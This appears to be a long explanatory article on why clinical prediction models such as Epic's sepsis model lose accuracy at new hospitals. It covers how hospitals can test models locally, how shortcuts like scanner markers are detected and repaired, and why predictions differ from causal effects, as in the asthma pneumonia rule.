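Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to hospitals, released a logistic regression model to predict sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

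*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, 7 per cent of which involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in other external tests.

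Part of the disagreement was about how to label sepsis cases. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but objects that Epic defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers imprecise and clinically unhelpful. The Michigan study changed both the hospital and the definition of sepsis, so we can't tell from its result how much each contributed to the lower accuracy.

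In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which combines many decision trees and can be adjusted to each hospital's past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tracked its performance over 227,091 encounters at four American health systems, all of which had adjusted it to local data before switching it on. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had found at its own test sites. The old model, still running in the background, had an AUC between 0.65 and 0.84. The two versions also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from local adjustment.

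Even with local adjustment, hospitals needed different alert thresholds to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases: 14 at Michigan, 29 at Oregon Health & Science University, 35 at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 37 at Emory in Atlanta. A patient with a score of 20 would trigger an alert at Michigan but at none of the others. At these thresholds, only 13 per cent of the patients flagged at Michigan had sepsis, compared with 26 per cent in Oregon. The analysis left out 10 to 30 per cent of sepsis cases at each site because those patients met the criteria within the first hour, before a blood count was available.

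The new model was already sending alerts, which may have influenced the labels in this study. The definition of sepsis required doctors to have ordered a culture and given antibiotics, and an alert could prompt them to do both. An alert could also lead to treatment that prevented the organ damage the definition also required. Sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels at all four sites and so show no sign of a large net effect, although the two influences could have partly cancelled out.

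### Whether better models stay better

A hospital choosing between several models may have only the developers' held-out scores to compare. In practice, models that score higher in the old setting often score higher in the new one too. But the two-hospital example suggests that choosing by these scores could lead the hospital to pick a worse model, since the model that does better at the first hospital can do worse at the second.

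In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models of many types and compared each one's accuracy on familiar data with its accuracy on data from a new source. They rescaled both accuracies so that an improvement from 98 to 99 per cent counts for more than one from 58 to 59. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, a straight line relating the two accounted for 99.7 per cent of the variation in accuracy on a newly collected version of the test set. For 162 models tested on satellite images from later years, the figure was 98.4 per cent. The models were usually less accurate on the new data, but their ranking stayed nearly the same.

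Training on more CIFAR-10 images moved models along the line but not above it. More data from the old setting therefore improved accuracy in the new one too, which could not happen in the marker example. The added images presumably taught the models features that were useful in both settings, whereas the model in the hospital table has only two features, and 1,000 patients are already enough to fit their weights.

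Miller and colleagues also found an exception in the Camelyon tissue images. Models with 95 per cent held-out accuracy at the hospitals that supplied their training data scored anywhere from about 50 to 95 per cent at a new hospital, so a high held-out score gave almost no indication of how a model would do elsewhere.

*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) reports cases on the same images in which the order reverses. The researchers took ten networks already trained on the Camelyon images and retrained the last layer of each many times, varying the random starting point and the length of training. Among versions of the same network, those that did better at the familiar hospitals tended to do worse at the new one. The pattern was faint until the researchers added versions deliberately trained to use different features.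 It disappeared when they pooled all ten networks and kept only the versions trained longest, which may explain why earlier studies missed it. They found inverse patterns to varying degrees in four of five further data sets, including Waterbirds.

A trend that is positive overall can also be negative for a subset of patients. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models on four collections of chest X-rays and tested them on a fifth. Across models, accuracy on the old and new data had a correlation of 0.86. The researchers then searched the 71,433 new images for a subset where the correlation was as low as possible. They found one of 55,000 images, more than three quarters of the total, where it was −0.60, so models that did better on the old data tended to do worse on those images.

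A search like this could produce such a result by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues selected the images using one group of models and measured the correlation on another. The correlation stayed positive in random subsets. The selected subset also showed a recognisable medical pattern, in that models that were better overall did worse on patients with diseases of the lung's lining. But the size of such subsets varied widely, and in a collection of pictures in different artistic styles, the largest contained only 6 per cent of the pictures.

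Without other evidence, choosing the model with the best held-out score is still reasonable. But the score does not show how accurate the model will be at the second hospital, or whether the models' ranking will reverse there.

### Testing on local cases

The second hospital can avoid most of this guesswork by testing the model on its own patients. It should take consecutive patients of the kind the model will be used for, and have doctors decide who has pneumonia without seeing the model's prediction. Hiding the model's output from all staff during the test also prevents the predictions from changing how patients are treated. In an article from MIT HST, Haoran Zhang, a co-author of the chest X-ray study with 1,800 models, also recommends thoroughly evaluating any outside model on your own data.

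This takes fewer cases than one might expect. If the model gets 80 per cent of n local cases right, the approximate 95 per cent margin is

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / n)

If a rule is right on 80 per cent of 200 new cases, the margin of error is 5.5 percentage points, so its true accuracy is probably between 74.5 and 85.5 per cent. Hoeffding's inequality gives a wider margin, 9.6 points, because it has to hold whatever the true accuracy is. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases, but 50 cases are enough to detect a fall from 90 to 50 per cent.

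The number of patients with the disease matters as much as the total. If 5 per cent of patients have pneumonia, a sample of 200 contains only about ten cases. If the model catches eight of them, its 80 per cent detection rate has a margin of error of roughly 25 percentage points. The hospital can include extra patients with pneumonia if it measures accuracy separately for patients with and without the disease, then weights the two figures by how common each group is among its patients.

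A model's performance can also decline over time. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (*Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, 2024) tested a network that recognises COVID-19 on chest X-rays from a single institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on the first set of patients and 0.67 on a second set that extended eleven months later. The two periods overlap, so time may not fully explain the drop.

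The easiest way to watch for such *drift* is to track the features and predictions, which requires no new diagnoses. If the marker goes from half the scans to all of them, the hospital will notice at once. But if it moves to a random half, or reverses, it still appears on 50 per cent of scans, and the average predicted risk stays at 50 per cent. The change then shows only in how the features combine. The share of marked scans that show an opacity falls from 74 per cent to 50 per cent if the marker is random, and to 26 per cent if it is reversed. Tracking would miss both changes if the marker were the model's only feature.

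The hospital therefore needs a steady supply of new diagnoses as well. Checking 50 patients a month would reveal a collapse in accuracy immediately, but at 90 per cent accuracy the monthly margin of error is about 8 percentage points, so a gradual decline would become clear only over several months. Frequent checks also produce false alarms. If each check uses a 5 per cent significance level, an unchanged model has a 46 per cent chance of failing at least one monthly check in a year. After an alarm, the hospital can check a fresh batch of patients before deciding whether to adjust the threshold, retrain the model or switch it off. It should also repeat the full local test whenever it buys a new scanner, changes who gets a portable scan or adopts a new definition of the disease, even if the monthly figures have not fallen.

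## Finding and removing a model's reliance on shortcuts

A local test can show that a model does badly at the second hospital, but not which feature causes the errors. Developers need to identify that feature before they can repair the model, and they can often do so from the first hospital's own records. Many papers call reliance on a shortcut the *Clever Hans effect*, after Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's body language (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *The Clever Hans Mirage*).

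### Splitting the accuracy by group

If somebody suspects the marker, the simplest check is to group the patients by disease and marker and measure the accuracy in each of the four groups. The hospital's logistic regression is right for all 900 patients whose marker matches their disease and wrong for the other 100. Its average accuracy is 90 per cent, but its worst-group accuracy is 0. Its *average group accuracy*, which counts the four groups equally, is 50 per cent, no better than guessing.

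A low score in one group doesn't prove that the model uses the feature that defines the group. Patients with pneumonia who can walk to the fixed scanner may have a milder form with fainter opacities, so even a model that ignored the marker might do worse on them.

### Editing the suspected feature

A more direct test is to change only the suspected feature and compare the predictions. Adding or removing the marker reverses the logistic regression's prediction for all 1,000 patients. For a patient with an opacity, removing the marker lowers the predicted risk from 97 to 31 per cent. Adding or removing the opacity also changes the predicted risk, but never enough to reverse the prediction.

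If a developer paints over the marker on a scan, the network's output may change because of the painted patch, which did not appear in the training images, rather than because the marker is gone. To check for this, the developer can paint a patch of the same size elsewhere on the scan and compare the outputs.

When the features are columns in a table, the developer can take the new values from another setting. In *From Training to Deployment*, Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues (2026) replace a feature's values at each hospital with random values from a reference hospital and record the average change in the predictions. They do this for at least three hospitals, then divide the variance of these averages by the square of their mean. The result is zero if the feature has the same distribution everywhere, and they treat a feature with a higher result as spurious.

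That inference fails if causal features also vary between hospitals. For example, if one hospital has older patients, the test flags age. The division also cancels out the feature's weight in a linear model, so a feature that barely affects the predictions can score as high as one that determines them. To judge how much the model relies on a feature, the developer should look at the average changes before dividing them.

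### Mapping what affects the prediction

Neither check helps if nobody has thought of the marker. An *attribution map* is a heatmap that scores each pixel by its contribution to the prediction. A common method, *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP), divides the model's output among the units that fed into it, in proportion to their contributions, and repeats this layer by layer back to the pixels. The hospital's logistic regression needs only one step. For a patient with both features, LRP divides the total log-odds of 3.583 into 2.197 for the marker and 1.386 for the opacity.

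A few maps can look reassuring because not every image contains the shortcut. *Spectral Relevance Analysis* (SpRAy) therefore compares the maps for a whole data set. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe the procedure:

1. Compute an attribution map for every image.
2. Measure how similar the maps are and link each one to its nearest neighbours.
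3. Use the links to place the maps as points in a space with few dimensions, where similar maps lie close together, and look for clusters.
4. Have somebody who knows the subject inspect each cluster and decide whether its images share a legitimate feature or a shortcut.

At the hospital, one cluster might have high scores in the corner of the scan and another in the lungs. The clusters would also provide *group labels*, which record each scan's disease and marker group, without anyone checking the scans one by one.

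### When explanations mislead

In a 2019 study, LRP highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses. The watermark was more common on horse pictures than on others, so the researchers concluded that the model relied on it. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a highlighted watermark justifies that conclusion. They trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs on three versions of the same 9,600 photographs. In the first version, 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of each had it, and in the third, none did. The watermark helped predict the label only in the first version, and the networks trained on that version did use the watermark. Their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on pictures where it was equally common for both animals.

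Clark and colleagues then made maps with five attribution methods, including two versions of LRP. A watermarked area typically received about twice the average score per pixel, whichever version of the training pictures the network had been trained on. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 45 to 67 per cent of the variation in that area's score, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been informative or equally common for both animals in training explained only 2 to 3 per cent. Watermark scores were highest for networks trained without any watermarks.

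A network may respond to an uninformative watermark because it has to discount the watermark to recognise the animal underneath, but that can't explain the scores from networks trained without watermarks. A simple edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the network, produced similar maps. Clark and colleagues also reversed the number code for brightness, so that dark pixels had high values. The pictures still showed the same thing, but with two of the methods the watermarked area now scored lower than the same area without a watermark.

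A bright spot over the hospital's marker would therefore be weak evidence that the network uses it. SpRAy clusters these maps, so it has the same weakness. In Delzer and Bender's tests, it sometimes grouped tissue images by a black bar, and faces by background colour, instead of by the shortcut under study. The bar and the background may have been additional shortcuts, or they may just have been conspicuous. Editing them would help to show which.

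Maps are also unsuited to features without a location, such as the overall brightness of an image. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Lateef and colleagues (2026) look for such features in models that answer questions about images. A second model scores each image for tens of thousands of words, such as "tattoo" or "hair". For each word, a linear regression finds the direction, called a *concept activation vector*, in the first model's internal values that best tracks these scores. They then calculate how much a small step in that direction would change the first model's answer, and apply a Bonferroni correction for the number of words.

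This avoids an error in simpler audits. At the first hospital, a model that used only the opacity would predict pneumonia for 74 per cent of marked scans and 26 per cent of unmarked ones. An audit that correlated its predictions with the marker would wrongly show that the model relied on the marker, although removing the marker would not change the predictions. Janizek and colleagues tested this with pictures of simple shapes, reversing the relation between shortcut and label between training and audit. Their method correctly identified the direction of the shortcut's effect in 92 per cent of cases, compared with 18 per cent for a correlational method. The correlational method did worse than guessing because the reversed relation gave the wrong direction.

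Concept ranking did not detect whether models relied on an object's horizontal or vertical position in the picture. The words it ranks highly can also mislead. When a model judged whether skin lesions were malignant, the high-ranking concepts included "tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae" (small bleeds under the skin), but the images that best matched them showed the blue or purple ink that dermatologists use to mark lesions for biopsy.

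Janizek and colleagues confirmed the ink's effect, which the concept names had only suggested, by adding coloured dots to generated pictures of skin. The dots always raised the predicted risk of malignancy for dark skin, but for light skin they did so only when the prompt contained no worked examples. A model's reliance on a shortcut can therefore depend on the prompt and the patient's skin tone.

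### Reweighting the groups

Once the hospital knows the marker is responsible, it could crop the corner out of every scan and retrain the model. But other parts of the image may reveal the scanner too. In the three-hospital study by Zech and colleagues, a network could often identify the hospital from a small region of the X-ray.

Another repair keeps the same scans but changes how much each one counts in training. The hospital counts each of the 100 patients in the small groups nine times as much as each of the other 900, so that all four groups count equally. The marker is then equally common with and without pneumonia, so its fitted weight falls from 2.197 to zero. The opacity's weight stays at 1.386, and the model uses the opacity to make its predictions.

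| Group | Patients | Original accuracy | Accuracy with equal group weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, marker | 450 | 100% | 80% |
| Pneumonia, no marker | 50 | 0% | 80% |
| No pneumonia, marker | 50 | 0% | 80% |
| No pneumonia, no marker | 450 | 100% | 80% |
| All patients | 1,000 | 90% | 80% |

Worst-group accuracy rises from 0 to 80 per cent, but the repaired model makes 100 more mistakes per 1,000 patients at the first hospital. A smaller correction gives the same predictions, because the model switches from the marker to the opacity once each patient in the small groups counts more than 2.25 times as much as the others.

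*Group distributionally robust optimisation* (Group DRO) sets the weights during training. Where ERM minimises the average loss, Group DRO minimises the highest average loss in any group:

minimise max_G R_G(f) over all f in F

Here R_G(f) is the average loss of the rule f in group G. Training repeatedly increases the weight of groups with a high loss. The original hospital model has an average loss of 0.14 bits in the large groups and 2.40 bits in the small ones, so the small groups gain weight until the loss is 0.72 bits in every group. In this example, Group DRO produces the same rule as equal weighting. If the opacity were harder to see in one group, that group would get more weight than the others.

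Group DRO can protect only the groups that someone has defined. If the hospital groups patients by disease alone, Group DRO would leave the original model unchanged, because that model is right for 90 per cent of patients in both groups. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that any division into two or more groups contains at least one group whose omission has one of two bad results. Either ERM already solves the Group DRO problem for the remaining groups, or some solution to that problem does worse than ERM on the omitted group.

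Reweighting can also fail when a large network memorises the small groups. In seven of Delzer and Bender's nine experiments, the original network classified every training image correctly, including those on which the shortcut was misleading. Giving an image extra weight has little effect when its loss is already close to zero. Group DRO therefore usually needs a strong penalty on large network weights, or early stopping.

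### Retraining only the last layer

*Deep Feature Reweighting* (DFR) assumes that the network has already learned the intended feature but gives it too little influence. It retrains only the last layer, using a data set with the same number of cases from each group. The hospital would use all 50 patients from each small group and 50 from each large one, or 200 in total.

Retraining only the last layer takes little computation and leaves the earlier layers unchanged. But if simplicity bias kept the network from learning to detect opacities, the new last layer can't use them. The size of the smallest group also limits the size of the balanced set. Ideally, the balanced set should contain only cases that the network has not trained on, because it may have memorised the others.

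### Looking for a rule that fits every setting

*Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, needs data from several settings instead of labels for each group. It looks for a representation Φ of the input for which the same final classifier w is best in every setting. Writing Rₑ for the average loss in setting e, the objective is

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, where w must minimise Rₑ(w′∘Φ) over all w′ for every e

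Suppose the hospital adds training data from a second hospital that uses the marker at random. If Φ contains the marker, the marker's best weight is 2.197 at the first hospital and zero at the second, so no single classifier is best at both. If Φ contains only the opacity, the opacity's best weight is 1.386 at both. IRM therefore keeps the opacity and drops the marker.

The constraint is hard to enforce exactly, because checking it means finding the best classifier again for every Φ. In practice, developers fix w = 1, let Φ produce the prediction directly, and add a penalty:

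minimise Σₑ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rₑ(w × Φ) at w = 1)²]

If rescaling the predictions would reduce the loss in some setting, the slope in that setting isn't zero and the penalty grows. λ sets the penalty's weight.

IRM fails in several situations. If both hospitals used the marker in the same way, its best weight would be the same at both, so the constraint would not exclude it. If pneumonia were much more common at one hospital, an opacity would indicate a different risk at each, and the constraint would exclude even the opacity. If a network memorises all its training cases, its loss and the slope are close to zero in every setting, so the penalty stops working.

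Whether a test detects a shortcut also depends on the pattern of differences between settings. Suppose three hospitals' equipment shifts a shortcut's values by −1, 1 and 1. In the linear model that Vlontzos and colleagues analyse, IRM misses this shortcut because it responds to the squares of the shifts, which are all equal, but their own test detects it. With shifts of 1, −1 and 0, IRM detects the shortcut, but their test misses it if the third hospital is the reference, because the other two hospitals' shifts are equally far from the reference's.

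Results on real data are mixed too. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, Gourabathina and colleagues report worst-group accuracy of 71.4 per cent for IRM and 41.7 per cent for ERM when training used race labels. On intensive-care records without group labels, IRM reached 64.7 per cent and ERM 72.1 per cent.

### Adding edited cases

In the year when all patients with pneumonia went to the portable scanner, the two small groups contained no scans, so reweighting couldn't help. The hospital could create the missing cases by adding a copy of each scan with the marker switched and the diagnosis unchanged. Adding these copies to the original 1,000 scans would give 2,000, with 500 in each group.

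*Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (CFKD) does this without requiring anyone to identify the shortcut first. A *counterfactual* here is an image altered just enough to reverse the model's prediction. CFKD uses a generative model to make counterfactuals, and a teacher, ideally a human expert, judges whether each new prediction is correct. Suppose that erasing the marker changes the prediction from pneumonia to no pneumonia. A radiologist who sees that the lungs are still diseased labels the altered scan "pneumonia", and CFKD adds it to the training data. If the alteration has removed the signs of disease instead, the new prediction is correct, and CFKD discards the image.

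The method needs no group labels, but it takes a lot of computation and depends on the quality of the altered images. It also needs a teacher who does not share the model's mistake.

### A comparison with very few exceptions

Delzer and Bender compared these repairs under conditions meant to resemble medical practice, where data are scarce and shortcuts can be strong. They used five collections of images:

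- *Squares* has artificial images. The label is the brightness of a small square, and the shortcut is the brightness of the background.
- *Smiling* has faces from CelebA. The shortcut is the opacity of an added watermark.
- *Blond* also has CelebA faces, with gender as the shortcut for hair colour.
- *Camelyon17* has tissue images from two hospitals. The shortcut for cancer is a colour cast that differs between them.
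- *Follicles* has 1,507 images of ovarian follicles. The label is their stage of development, which depends on layers of cells, and the shortcut is their size.

The first four datasets come in two versions of 1,000 images each. In the symmetric version, the shortcut predicts the correct class for 98 per cent of the images in each class. In the asymmetric version, one value of the shortcut appears in 98 per cent of one class and half of the other. In both cases, the smallest groups have eight training images and two *validation* images, which developers use to choose between versions of a model. Follicles keeps its natural proportions, with at least 93 training images per group.

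Besides DFR, Group DRO and CFKD, the study includes two methods based on concept activation vectors. P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's internal values that corresponds to the shortcut and removes it. RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty for responding to that direction. All five methods started from the same ERM-trained networks. The table gives average group accuracy on test images, with correct group labels for the four methods that need them. The last two rows average over the nine experiments.

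| Data set | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | 94.5% | 79.6% | 78.6% | 61.3% | 52.1% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1% | 91.5% | 92.4% | 85.2% | 77.1% | 73.9% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3% | 79.6% | 68.7% | 65.9% | 56.3% | 57.5% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4% | 86.6% | 80.5% | 65.6% | 64.0% | 58.2% |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7% | 79.1% | 74.5% | 74.4% | 73.0% | 73.1% |
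| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2% | 87.2% | 78.6% | 77.1% | 77.2% | 76.9% |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% | 72.1% | 72.6% | 63.2% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4% | 75.4% | 75.1% | 81.5% | 81.0% | 81.8% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 83.9% | 79.8% | 76.6% | 79.2% | 82.7% |
| Mean | 64.7% | 84.1% | 78.9% | 75.2% | 71.3% | 68.8% |
| Mean worst-group accuracy | 22.3% | 63.4% | 60.5% | 47.9% | 48.4% | 35.8% |

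Validation scores had barely revealed the uncorrected networks' reliance on shortcuts. On symmetric Camelyon17, the network scored 99 per cent on validation images, which contained the same shortcut, but 55.3 per cent on the balanced test.

CFKD came first in six of the nine experiments. But on asymmetric Camelyon17 it did not improve average group accuracy, and worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1 to 36.2 per cent. Delzer and Bender could not find out why, because judging the altered tissue images takes a specialist. CFKD's lead over RR-ClArC is much smaller in worst-group accuracy than in average group accuracy.

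The design probably favoured CFKD. Its teacher was a network trained on balanced data rather than a human, so it had learned from many more exceptions than the other methods could use, although those methods had correct group labels and CFKD did not. Both authors had also worked on CFKD before. DFR had to use images on which the network being corrected had already trained. In most experiments, it had 32 images, all of which the network already classified correctly, so retraining had almost no errors to correct. DFR came second on Follicles, where it had 372 images and the network still misclassified some of them.

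### Why few exceptions make the choice unreliable

Correct group labels are rarely available, so Delzer and Bender repeated the comparison with labels from SpRAy. They obtained usable labels in only five of the nine experiments, mostly by drawing the clusters by hand, because automatic clustering almost never worked. In one small group, only 20 per cent of the labels were correct. With SpRAy's labels, RR-ClArC's score on Follicles fell from 79.8 to 68.8 per cent, below the uncorrected network's score.

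Wrong labels are especially harmful when a developer is choosing between versions of a repaired model. If a small group has two validation images, its measured accuracy can only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent. A version that is right half the time in each of two such groups will still classify all four images correctly one time in 16. Among 20 such versions whose mistakes are independent, there is a 72 per cent chance that at least one gets a perfect score.

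P-ClArC and RR-ClArC have many settings to choose, so there are many chances for one version to do well in validation by luck. Even on Follicles, which has more validation images, the version of P-ClArC that did best in validation scored 76.6 per cent on the test, while a rejected version would have scored 81.1. DFR and Group DRO have fewer settings, which limits the harm from choosing a version because of a lucky score.

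### When plain ERM does as well

Delzer and Bender acknowledge that earlier benchmark studies sometimes found that ERM matched or beat the special methods. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, for example, the best of the three special methods beat ERM by less than a point on Waterbirds and not at all on Camelyon.

This is partly because models trained on some data sets need little repair. Gourabathina and colleagues compared 24 existing methods with their own, MARLA, on seven data sets, though they did not test every method on every data set. MARLA needs no group labels. It gives more weight to cases where the ERM model gave the correct label a low probability, and it adjusts the last layer only along the few directions in which those cases vary most.

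On GRACE, a register of heart patients, ERM without group labels had a worst-group accuracy of 93.3 per cent, just 1.8 points below its average accuracy. MARLA reached 94.2 per cent, a difference within the variation between runs. Most special methods did worse than ERM, and one scored only 43.0 per cent. DFR helped on two datasets where ERM's worst group was further below its average. On Waterbirds the gap was 15 points, and DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 69.1 to 89.0 per cent. On CheXpert the gap was 47 points, and DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7 to 75.8 per cent, while average accuracy fell from 88.6 to 79.1 per cent. But a large gap doesn't guarantee that DFR will help. It slightly lowered worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence contradicts another and the gap was almost 15 points.

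The information available for choosing a method's settings can matter more than the method itself. *Just Train Twice* trains a model, then trains again with extra weight on the cases the first model got wrong. Choosing its settings without group labels gave a worst-group accuracy of 71.2 per cent on Waterbirds, close to ERM's, and 48.3 per cent on CelebA, well below ERM's 57.6. Choosing them with group labels raised these figures to 86.7 and 81.1 per cent.

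The "plain ERM" baseline also varies between studies. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 32.2 per cent in Li and colleagues' comparison and 69.1 per cent in Gourabathina and colleagues', which used a network pretrained on ImageNet. This 36.9-point difference is larger than the gain from most repairs.

*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) adds that which methods perform best depends on the data set. In published results, methods' worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds correlated only mildly with that on CelebA. The correlation between Waterbirds and NICO++, another image collection, was negative, and the best method on Waterbirds was second-worst on NICO++. Scores varied by similar amounts on Waterbirds and NICO++, around averages of 78.4 and 37.8 per cent respectively, so the negative correlation was not caused by all the methods reaching the maximum on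 one of them.

The hospital should therefore test a few repairs against ERM on its own patients rather than simply adopt the winner of a published comparison. The test needs enough exceptions, such as patients who have pneumonia but no marker. If a repaired model is right for 80 per cent of these patients, measuring its accuracy to within 5 percentage points takes about 250 of them. They make up 5 per cent of the hospital's records, so an ordinary sample would have to include about 5,000 people. The hospital can find these patients faster by searching its archive for unmarked pneumonia scans that the model wasn't trained on.

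## Establishing that one thing causes another

A model that no longer relies on the scanner marker may predict pneumonia well at many hospitals, but its predictions don't show which treatment would save a patient. Whether doctors need to know about causes depends on the decision they have to make.

### When a forecast is enough

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, compare two people making decisions about rain. One sees clouds and wonders whether to take an umbrella to work. The other faces a drought and wonders whether to pay for a rain dance. The first needs only a forecast, because an umbrella keeps its owner dry without affecting the weather, but the second needs to know whether the dance causes rain.

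Write X₀ for the choice, Y for the outcome and π for the payoff. A small change in the choice changes the payoff by

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y × ∂Y/∂X₀)

The first term, the direct benefit of the choice, depends on Y, so the decision-maker has to predict Y. The second term contains ∂Y/∂X₀, the causal effect of the choice on the outcome. The second term is zero for the umbrella, and the first term is zero for the rain dance. Many medical decisions involve both terms.

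In his 2001 essay *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, the statistician Leo Breiman objected that most statisticians assumed a particular model of how their data arose and drew conclusions from it, even when it described nature badly. He argued for treating the process that produced the data as unknown and judging an algorithm by how accurately it predicts new cases.

Hip and knee replacements show how useful this can be. Recovery takes months, so the operation is futile for someone who will soon die of something else. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model on insurance claims from 65,395 older Americans who had the surgery and tested it on another 32,695. Overall, 4.2 per cent of patients died between one and twelve months after surgery, but among the tenth with the highest predicted risk, 24.2 per cent did. The researchers estimate that giving the high-risk patients' operations to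 eligible patients of median risk would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year across Medicare, the public insurance programme. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived. The researchers excluded deaths in the first month because the surgery itself may cause them, and including them would turn the forecast into a causal question.

The returns can be large in other fields too. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) calculated the social return on algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education, and found that each more than paid for itself. They call for more development and careful evaluation, but do not conclude that governments should necessarily expand these programmes.

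But predicting who will do badly is different from predicting whom an action will help. In *Fixing Big Data's Blind Spot* (Chipman, 2017), the economist Susan Athey objects that predicting which patients will soon die does not show which of the others would benefit most from a new hip. Kleinberg and colleagues did check whether patients at higher risk of dying had more physiotherapy, joint injections or visits for joint pain, and found no significant difference. This suggests that those patients did not need surgery more, but such treatments and visits measure benefit only indirectly. Athey also cites a company that was trying to keep its customers, where the group most likely to leave and the group that responded best to its efforts overlapped by only 50 per cent.

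A prediction problem can also contain a causal question. Judges who decide whom to jail before trial must predict who would commit a crime if released, but court records show only what released defendants did. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues find in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* that algorithmic predictions could reduce both crime and the percentage of African-Americans and Hispanics in jail. They add that achieving such gains requires unbiased estimates of what would have happened if the judge had decided differently.

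The weights of a predictive model are poor estimates of causal effects. Suppose a regression estimates one feature's weight as 1 ± 0.001 and another's as 4 ± 10. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that shrinking the second weight, perhaps to zero, could improve predictions because the estimate is mostly noise. Many learning methods are designed to shrink weights this way, so a feature with a weight of zero may still have an effect.

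### The asthma rule

In the 1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh wanted to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes a rule learner trained on 9,847 hospital patients and tested on 4,352. The learner produced rules such as "if systolic blood pressure is below 60, predict high risk".

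A second program chose among the rules according to the weight given to each kind of mistake. When both kinds had equal weight, the chosen rules classified 98.9 per cent of test patients as low risk, and 422 of those patients died. When classifying a dying patient as low risk had 30 times the weight of the opposite mistake, the rules classified 34.9 per cent as low risk, and 15 of them died. This 1 per cent death rate was what the doctors wanted, although overall accuracy fell from 89.9 to 44.6 per cent.

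All these patients were in hospital, however. Ambrosino and colleagues warn that their model assumes low-risk inpatients would do no worse at home.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, published two decades later, describes a rule that shows why that assumption mattered. On one of the project's datasets, the rule learner produced a rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients, although doctors regard asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia. The paper explains that asthmatics usually went directly to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that their death rate fell below average.

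This explanation began as the doctors' judgement. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of an AAAS talk, reports that they considered the rule at a project meeting and decided that it probably reflected a true pattern. *Transparent ML* (Caruana, 2017) adds that asthmatics often seek care sooner. Selection may also have contributed, since the records covered only inpatients. If doctors admitted asthmatics for milder pneumonia than they did other patients, the asthmatics in the data would have been less ill to begin with.

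This example uses invented numbers to show how treatment alone could produce the rule. It assumes no other confounding, so patients who get intensive care are otherwise comparable to those who don't.

| | Get intensive care | Die with it | Die without it | Die overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 90% | 5% | 30% | 7.5% |
| No asthma | 20% | 4% | 12% | 10.4% |

The overall death rate for asthmatics is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 30 = 7.5 per cent. The rule "asthma ⇒ lower risk" is therefore right as long as doctors keep treating patients as they do now. A test on held-out data would confirm it, and so would a test at any hospital that treats patients the same way. But if the hospital sent home everyone with a predicted risk below 8 per cent, it would send home the asthmatics, and 30 per cent of them would die.

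Following the rule would also give scarce intensive care beds to the wrong patients. Intensive care saves 25 of every 100 asthmatics and 8 of every 100 other patients, but a hospital that ranked patients by predicted risk would put the asthmatics last.

Deleting the asthma feature does not solve the problem. If one patient in ten has asthma, a model without the feature predicts a risk of 10.1 per cent for everybody, which is a third of the risk an asthmatic would face without intensive care. Changing the feature's weight by hand from negative to positive corrects the direction, but somebody has to work out the size of the weight from information outside the model.

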